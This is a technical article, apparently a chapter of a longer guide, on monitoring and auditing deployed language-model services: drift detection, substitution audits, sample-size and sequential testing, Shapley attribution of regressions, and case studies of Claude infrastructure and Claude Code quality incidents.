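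Hashing a customer's details does not make them anonymous. If policy numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and anyone with the hash can try them all on an ordinary computer within minutes. The insurer should therefore hash its prompt template before the software fills in the customer's details. This also keeps the hash the same across customers, so staff can use it to find every reply the template produced.

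The conventions include an optional event that carries the text of a model call separately from the trace, as Wang describes. This separation would let the insurer delete conversations after, say, 30 days, or later if the law requires, and keep the version records for years. Staff could then still find out which index the system used to answer a customer's question, but they couldn't replay the request.

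### Sampling and rare failures

To save money, many operators keep only a random sample of traces. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and a fault affects 100 of them. With a 1% sample, the operator keeps one faulty trace a day on average, and the chance of keeping none that day is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Choosing which traces to keep is difficult because software often can't distinguish a bad reply from a normal one. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that should be available when a span starts, so that a program can use them to decide whether to keep it: the operation, provider, requested model, server address and port. None of them indicates whether the reply will be good. An operator can wait until requests finish and keep those that were slow or unsuccessful, but this would have missed the windscreen answer, which was neither. A customer's complaint would identify it, though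 perhaps not until a week later.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the hashes for every request and sampling only the full text, which is the expensive part. It keeps the full text of all requests for a short period, then deletes it except for a random sample and any conversation a customer has complained about. Its privacy rules still limit how long it can keep the sample and those conversations.

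### Hosted models that report only a name

The complaint sorter's traces can identify the model only by name. The standard field for the model that responded is meant to hold the exact name of the model used, but the client library can only copy the name the provider returns. The provider field may also be wrong, because several companies offer services compatible with OpenAI's interface, and the library may not detect which one it is calling.

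OpenTelemetry has a separate field for OpenAI's system fingerprint, which can reveal some changes made under the same model name. The insurer should save the fingerprint whenever a response includes one, along with the response ID, the model name it requested and the model name it received. It should also save the exact time of each response so that staff can compare a run of strange labels with the provider's dated notices. For the image fault that OpenAI fixed on September 25, staff could use these times to identify which photographed letters the model had read before the fix.

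## Detecting that behaviour has changed

A provider can change a hosted model, or the software around it, without changing the name the insurer saves with each reply. To catch this, staff have to check whether today's replies differ from last month's by more than the usual variation. The same check helps with the assistant the insurer runs in-house, because a lockfile can't show the effect of an undeclared coupling.

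### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a model service can change. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. On whether numbers were prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. OpenAI offered the two GPT-4 snapshots separately, so a customer who had pinned the March one would have seen no change until it was retired. Many readers nonetheless concluded that OpenAI had quietly made its model worse.

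In the first version of the paper, all the test numbers were prime. Measured accuracy fell even further on that test, from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A model can get full marks on such a test by always answering "prime", and it will get none if it always answers "composite". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers for their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost a capability.

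This criticism doesn't apply directly to the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%, which come from a revised version of the study that added 500 composite numbers. The model's June version classified nearly 99% of the numbers as composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test. The March version's 84% is much better than guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and so easy to recognise.

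The clearest change was in how the model replied. The prompt asked it to think step by step. The March version did, and its replies averaged 638 characters. The June version's replies averaged four characters, little more than "Yes" or "No". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a change can break a product even if the model still has the capability. Anyone recording reply length would have noticed the change within a few questions, without knowing which numbers were prime.

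### Repeating a benchmark

The most direct way to monitor a model is to ask it the same questions at regular intervals and compare the scores. A drop in scores is easy to interpret, especially if the questions resemble the customer's own work, but frequent testing is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five hosted models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

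Scores also discard most of the information in a reply. If the complaint sorter used to mislabel a letter as "billing" and now mislabels it as "fraud", its accuracy is unchanged, but the letter now goes to a different team.

### Comparing samples of text

A more general approach tests whether two sets of replies came from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies have the same token and use this count as a measure of similarity. They then calculate a distance between the reference model P and the tested service Q:

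distance = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

Suppose the complaint sorter used to label a borderline letter "urgent" 80% of the time and now does so 60% of the time. Two old labels match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two new ones with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. An old and a new label match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical. The measured distance varies from sample to sample, so the test compares it with the distances that arise when both sets come from the reference model.

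With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but few customers would mind that difference.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights at both of the precisions the researchers considered acceptable. Each audit cost less than $1. Some deviations were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded that company and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

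A difference in distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely next tokens along with the text. These are much more informative than one sampled token. If a token's probability falls from 61% to 55%, it takes hundreds of samples to notice the change from the text alone. The change is visible immediately in the logprobs, which otherwise fluctuate only slightly because of how servers do arithmetic.

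The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. To compare two periods, it works as follows:

1. Collect *N* responses from each period. If a token is missing from a response's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list.
2. Average each token's logprob within each period.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average these differences. The result is the test statistic *S*.
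4. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups of *N* and calculate *S* again. Repeat many times.
5. The share of these random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Here is an invented example with two tokens and four responses from each period:

| | "Hello" | Average | "Hi" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 |
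| This week | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.00, −0.98, −1.02, −1.00 | −1.00 |

The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so *S* = 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real division, and the same division with the two groups swapped, give an *S* as large as 0.15, because every other division mixes the two weeks and brings the averages closer. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, below the usual 5% limit. With three responses from each week, the p-value could not have been lower than 2/20, or 10%, however large the change.

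To measure how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They rated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
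| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The cost advantage is much clearer than the accuracy advantage, since the confidence intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap. The costs assume one response per prompt each hour, but the test uses ten, so the service may have been running a changed model for several hours before all ten are collected. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

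The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months, for a combined 42.8 years of tracking, or about 375,000 hourly checks. A test at the 5% level would have flagged nearly 19,000 of these checks even if nothing had ever changed. They therefore replaced the p-value with a stricter rule, comparing consecutive sets of 24 responses and flagging a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

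The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. Published weights do not guarantee stable behaviour, because each host chooses its own software and precision. The rule flagged none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although at the survey's average rate it would have flagged about six changes in their 6.9 years of combined tracking. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models steadier than most hosts kept theirs, although the rule could have missed small changes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, showed a change on Microsoft's Azure service, so stability depends on the host as well as the developer.

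The survey has no ground truth to check its detections against. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to share details of the suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. At least one detection was probably trivial, because the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests an edit to the tokenizer. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU driver, or show whether the answers got worse. It also needs logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. A provider can stop returning logprobs. It can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter.

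### Detecting changes from a few words

Newer methods get close to this sensitivity without logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely first word of the model's output. At temperature 0, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other, because tiny numerical differences determine which ranks higher. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model gives the same word every time.

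B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. At every check, it sends five of these prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed and a prompt is evenly tied between two answers, its three answers will all agree a quarter of the time. All five prompts will each give three matching answers in only about one check in a thousand (1/4⁵), so this result is strong evidence that the model has changed.

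B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best rival text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67. Border inputs were found on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, compared with the 23% that offered logprobs in the earlier survey. In a separate 23-day trial, B3IT detected lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on January 29, 2026. The insurer could run the same check on its complaint sorter for about 18 cents a month.

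### Checking for a substituted model

Change detection compares a service with its own past, so it can't reveal that a provider has used the wrong model from the start. A company that hosts an open-weight model can save money by answering with a smaller or more heavily quantized one. To detect this, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the advertised model for comparison.

Simple checks are easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues found that asking models for their names became much less reliable when a system prompt told non-Llama models that they were Llama. Even correct replies gave only the model's family, not its size or precision. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' text from that of 8-bit copies, but accuracy ranged from about 49% to 52%, no better than guessing.

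Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tests a model's identity by its biases when asked to choose at random. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner collected one-word answers to ten such questions in four languages from 165 models and compared their distributions. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors.

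Even at that error rate, most alarms could be false. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the method would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the other 950. The 7.3% also comes from comparing two halves of the same data. When Bruckner compared one provider's version of a model with another's, as a real audit would, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Ten of 34 such pairs differed strongly, and Bruckner offers innocent explanations such as updated weights or permitted quantization.

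Honest providers also choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, all of which alter the text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that tolerates a modest temperature change well, flagging it only 8% of the time. The test was less good at estimating what share of replies came from a substitute model, putting it at 53% when the true share was 100%.

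A provider can also hide a substitution by using the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this. The auditor runs the advertised model's weights and calculates how surprising each reply is to that model:

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ*²)

Here *sₜ* is the negative logprob of the token at position *t*, *Hₜ* is its expected value and *σₜ*² is its variance. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all the replies together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. Replies from another model still stand out after this adjustment, so the auditor counts the replies with *z* above 3 and compares the count with the number the real model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

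The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints believed to serve the advertised model. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It detected nothing in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform. A customer would probably have trouble noticing that swap too. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a GPU, but it requires the weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

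Occasional extreme deviations may matter more than the average deviation. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured both on seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Neither had much connection with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But on services with large extreme deviations, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, fell as tasks involved more model output. A long task gives a faulty server more chances to spoil the result. Seven services are too few to establish this effect, but the finding is a reason to investigate further.

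A provider that recognises test prompts can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can make test prompts harder to recognise by writing new ones that resemble ordinary traffic, but the output text alone can't prove which model ran. That would take evidence from the hardware or a cryptographic proof.

### Monitoring your own system

The insurer can test its in-house assistant more strictly than any hosted model because it controls how the model's calculations are run. Each night it can send the assistant the same 200 questions, with deterministic mode on and a frozen copy of the index. Every reply should match the saved one byte for byte, so even one different word shows that something has changed. A second run with the live index shows whether the latest edits to the policy documents have caused problems.

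Fixed questions cover only what somebody thought to ask, so staff also need to watch live traffic. Chen and colleagues tracked how often models answered at all, how long their replies were and how often the final answer differed between versions. A system with a search index needs a measure of retrieval as well:

| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions refused | An overly strict guardrail | More off-topic questions |
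| Typical reply length | A faulty prompt edit | More simple questions |
| Share of test questions for which the index returns the right passage | An index that doesn't match its embedding model | Staff have moved the passage to a new document |
| Share of test questions whose final answer has changed | A new checkpoint or adapter | Random variation, if deterministic mode is off |

Live figures can change because customers ask different questions. In a cold week, for example, more people ask about burst pipes, and the answers may be longer than usual. If the replies to the fixed questions stay the same, a change in customers' questions is the more likely explanation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other places where drift can begin, including tools, user feedback and the rules for refusing requests.

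Many operators use a second language model as a judge to score live replies. If the judge is a hosted model, it may change too, so a lower score could mean that the assistant got worse or that the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of old replies that people have already marked. The assistant can't affect those replies, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another in 60 simulated runs, and the check identified the judge as the cause every time.

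### How many test tasks are enough

Suppose the insurer's assistant used to complete 80% of test tasks correctly and staff want to know whether a new version has fallen to 77%. If they test the versions on separate sets of tasks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, each version needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940 tasks.

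The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The last term is the difference squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks per version, staff could reliably detect only falls of about 12 percentage points or more. A test that small can catch a broken index, but it will usually miss a slight decline in quality.

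Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed. Some tasks are easy and others hard, and with separate sets, one version may do worse simply because it got more of the hard ones. With the same set, staff can ignore every task on which the versions agree. Suppose 5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. The net fall is still 3 points, but now

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600 tasks.

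The saving from pairing depends on how often the two versions disagree. If their results were unrelated, they would disagree on about 34% of tasks and pairing would save nothing. Random variation between runs adds disagreements, which reduces the saving.

### Why frequent testing causes false alarms

These calculations are for a test that staff run once. If they run it every night with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they should expect about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of at least one in the first 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Watching four signals instead of one produces more false alarms. Staff who have investigated a dozen of them may well ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

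Li tested a common monitoring method on simulated streams of scores in which nothing changed. The method repeats a significance test at the 5% level on the latest scores whenever a new one arrives, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams.

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of nightly tests, the limit for each test becomes 0.014%, and the 1.96 in the formulas becomes about 3.8. This nearly triples the number of tasks needed each night. Staff must also decide in advance how many tests they will run.

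Anytime-valid tests remove that requirement. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that these tests limit false alarms however the auditor chooses the samples or decides when to stop. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The score starts at 1. If the assistant's normal success rate is 80%, each failure can multiply the score by 1.4 and each success by 0.9. As long as the rate stays at 80%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if staff check it after every task for years.

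If the success rate falls to 60%, the score grows by about 7% per task and reaches 20 after roughly 40 tasks. With these multipliers, a fall to 77% would usually go unnoticed, because successes would still lower the score slightly faster than failures raised it. Smaller bets can detect small declines but take longer, so staff must decide which declines are worth detecting before choosing the multipliers.

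## Finding which part caused the change

Once a test shows that the assistant is getting worse, the staff must work out which part to repair. Over two weeks, the insurer installs a new embedding model and rebuilds the index with it (E), makes the guardrail stricter (G) and edits the system prompt (P). The share of requests the assistant handles successfully falls from 84% to 72%. The embedding model and the index count as one change because restoring only one would leave them mismatched.

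### From the change log to a replay

The quickest check is to set the success rate beside the log of changes, as Cesarano and Monperrus recommend:

| Day | Change | Success rate afterwards | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E: embedding model and index | 80% | 4 |
| 5 | G: guardrail | 78% | 2 |
| 11 | P: prompt | 72% | 6 |

The prompt edit looks like the main cause, but the log isn't enough to tell whether the edit would have done any harm if the staff had made it before the other changes.

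Next, the staff can group the replies by the versions recorded with them. This works well if the old and new versions ran side by side, for example because half the customers kept the old prompt for three days. Both groups then asked questions in the same weather and used the same claims database. The system must assign customers to the groups at random, because otherwise one group may ask harder questions. If every customer switched at midnight, grouping by version is the same as grouping by date and reveals nothing that the log doesn't already show.

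A replay avoids this problem by sending the same stored requests through different assemblies. The staff should draw the requests at random from all the stored ones. If they replay only failures, some will succeed the second time by luck, and any assembly they try will look like an improvement.

Replaying a request must not repeat its effects. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat completed actions, including payments. The insurer's replay should therefore return the recorded result of each tool call instead of calling the tool. This fails when the model words a call differently and the record has no match, so the staff also need a test copy of the claims database.

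The first replay should compare the complete old assembly with the complete new one. If they score 84% and 72%, the replay has reproduced the fault and the staff can start swapping parts. If both score 84%, the cause lies outside the assembly, perhaps in the live database or the mix of questions.

### Restoring parts and testing combinations

With three changes there are eight possible assemblies, and the staff replay the same requests through all of them:

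| Changes in place | Fall from 84%, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| E | 4 |
| G | 2 |
| P | 0 |
| E and G | 6 |
| E and P | 10 |
| G and P | 2 |
| E, G and P | 12 |

Restoring only the old embedding model and index in the current assembly, with G and P left in place, reduces the fall from 12 points to 2, a recovery of 10. Restoring only the guardrail recovers 2 points (12 − 10), and restoring only the prompt recovers 6 (12 − 6). These recoveries total 18 points, more than the 12 the assistant lost.

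The extra 6 points come from an interaction between E and P. E alone causes a 4-point fall and P alone causes none, but together they cause a 10-point fall. Restoring either one recovers the 6 points lost only when both are present, so the sum counts those points twice. Adding each change separately to the old assembly misses the interaction, because no test includes both E and P, and the falls add up to only 6 points.

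The traces might explain the interaction. Perhaps the new index often ranks the right passage second, and the edited prompt tells the model to rely on the first passage. The same instruction did no harm with the old index, which usually ranked the right passage first.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the 12 points without counting any of them twice. It considers every order in which the staff could have made the changes, records how much each change adds to the fall when its turn comes, and averages the results:

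| Order | E | G | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, G, P | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| E, P, G | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| G, E, P | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| G, P, E | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| P, E, G | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| P, G, E | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **2** | **3** |

The shares of 7, 2 and 3 add up to 12. The first row shows the order in which the insurer actually made the changes, which is why the prompt seemed to be at fault in the log. If the staff had edited the prompt on day 1, the edit would have looked harmless in the log, and E would have seemed responsible for 10 points.

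The eight replays are controlled experiments, so the differences between them show what each change causes on these requests. The shares add no evidence. They split the 6 joint points equally between E and P by convention, and no single change causes a fall of 7 or 3 points in any replay. A different set of requests could give different shares.

The shares also don't show what to repair. Restoring E brings success back to 82%, and restoring P as well adds nothing. If the insurer needs to keep the new embedding model, restoring the old prompt brings success to 78%, and a prompt written for the new index might do better. The 2 points lost to the guardrail may result from blocking improper promises about payouts, in which case the staff may choose to leave the guardrail as it is.

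The number of assemblies doubles with each change, so ten changes would need 1,024. A binary search through the change log needs only about four tests. It repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining list to find the change after which success first fell below a set limit. But it finds only one change, which in this example would be the prompt edit if the limit were 75%. A better compromise is to restore each of the ten changes alone and then each of the 45 pairs, or to average over a random sample of orders.

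Experiments on AI agents suggest that testing combinations of changes is worth the extra effort. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, replaced prompts, policy texts and settings in a simulated telephone company's support agent. Replacing one item alone affected the result in 11.4% of cases, compared with 31.0% when other replacements were also in place. *VERSE* (2026) reports that injecting two faults into successful runs changed the outcome of 81.0% of them, more than either fault alone. This is weaker evidence, because two faults that never interacted would also change the outcome of more runs than one.

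### When the data changed

The success rate can fall even when every version stays the same. Suppose 70% of questions are about cover and 30% are about claims, and the assistant succeeds on 90% of the cover questions and 70% of the claims questions. The overall rate is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84%. After a storm, half the questions are about claims, and the overall rate falls to 80% even though no part is at fault.

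If the assistant also gets worse at claims questions, dropping from 70% to 60%, the overall rate falls 9 points to 75%. If the staff calculate the effect of the changed mix of questions first, they attribute 4 points to the mix and 5 to the worse answers. If they start with the effect of the worse answers on the old mix, they attribute 3 points to the answers and 6 to the mix. The Shapley method averages the two orders, which gives 5 points to the mix and 4 to the answers. The staff should fix the handling of claims questions either way.

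The documents in an index are data too. If the insurer updated its policy documents when it installed the new embedding model, E combines two changes. The staff can separate them by using the old embedding model to index the new documents and the new model to index the old ones. Each index works with the model that built it, so both tests are valid.

Training data takes more compute to test. If staff suspect a new adapter trained on an edited set of customer letters, they would have to train another on the old letters with everything else unchanged. Results vary between training runs, so they would need to train several adapters on each version of the dataset and compare the average results. This is practical for a small adapter but rarely for a base checkpoint.

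### Three faults in Claude's servers, 2025

In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Claude made its replies worse for some users. The main account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of processor, and customers reached it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon's Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
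| August 5 | A routing fault begins to send about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs |
| August 25–26 | New deployments introduce two faults in how the software generates tokens |
| August 29 | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the configuration that was corrupting some output |
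| September 4 | It corrects the routing and reverses the other token-generation change for Haiku 3.5 |
| September 12 | It reverses that change for Opus 3 |
| September 18 | The routing fix finishes reaching Bedrock |

The overall percentages understate how badly the routing fault affected some users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so users comparing notes would have reached contradictory conclusions. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted, while misrouting on Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

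The other two faults had different symptoms. The faulty configuration on Google's TPU processors sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The other fault was in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable next tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

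In two of the three cases, therefore, a later change exposed or worsened an earlier fault, as in the insurer's interaction between E and P. An engineer reading the change log would suspect the load balancing change of August 29, but undoing it would only have reduced the misrouting.

Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and trials on small groups of users. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they lacked examples to replay. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

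Anthropic relied heavily on users' reports to separate the faults, and in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for helping to "identify and isolate" the bugs. The fault in the approximate method was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

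Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live service. The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, criticised an apparent lack of unit tests and the plan to rely on more evaluations. His criticism is strongest for the approximate method, because a simple test could compare its results with the exact answer at many batch sizes. Finding the routing fault, however, required a check on the live servers.

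None of these faults changed a checkpoint, so good and bad replies could have carried the same identifiers for the model, prompt and settings. Anthropic would have needed a record of the server group and software build behind each reply to separate the good replies from the bad by version.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints shows how long each of the three changes lasted and which models it affected:

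| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared old reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Two of the changes overlapped for nearly two weeks, and for six days in April none was in effect. Anthropic could quickly rule out the API and the inference software, which narrowed the search to what Claude Code added to each request.

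The company's tests had at least partly detected the effect of the first change. They showed that medium effort slightly lowered intelligence but made waits much shorter, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible, so Anthropic restored the old default.

The second change was harder to diagnose because the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also complicated the diagnosis. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes caused separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

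After finding the bug, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. With access to all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Because the code was already known to be faulty, the test doesn't show how many false alarms the tool would raise in ordinary use.

Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline from the length limits. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits from the prompt. One bad result among several evaluations could be chance, but a similar drop on two models makes that less likely.

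Anthropic says the line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it alone to an older prompt might have shown no effect. Similarly, the insurer's prompt edit causes a 6-point drop in the full assembly but no drop on its own. Ablation finds such effects because it removes one line while leaving the others in place.

Customers' logs also provided some evidence. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before researching the problem. Such logs can show that behaviour has changed, but someone without Anthropic's change log would have trouble tracing the shift to three separate changes.

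Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. More of its staff will use the public build. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it will add longer trial periods and gradual rollouts. Gradual rollouts also keep old and new versions in use at the same time, so they can be compared directly.

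### Automatic attribution

Investigations like these take weeks, and researchers have tried using language models for part of the work. Most studies start with the trace of a failed task that several agents worked on together. The goal is to identify which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts used this definition to label the 184 failures in the Who&When benchmark. They spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

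Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.6 and Opus 5, on Who&When. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on teams assembled by an algorithm and 39.3% on a hand-built system with longer traces. The percentages fit test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the second figure probably means 11 correct answers out of 28.

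Complete traces also help. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with every agent's full input as well as its output. With this information, its method identified the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. For an insurer that can afford only one improvement, recording full inputs looks like a better investment than automated replay.

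| Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, assembled teams, best 2026 models | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system, best 2026 models | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Reported accuracy is much higher on artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier that found the right step in 88.5% of failures made by injecting an error into a run. The same method found it in 27.1% of the natural failures collected by Chen and colleagues. The classifier was still 86.8% accurate on injected failures when the researchers hid the content words, which suggests that it relied heavily on the form of the text.

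*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains how that can happen. In one agent system in the same benchmark, Who&When Pro, injecting an error leaves no recorded reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. A method that learns this clue will be of little use on real failures, so an operator choosing a tool should ask for its results on failures that were not injected.

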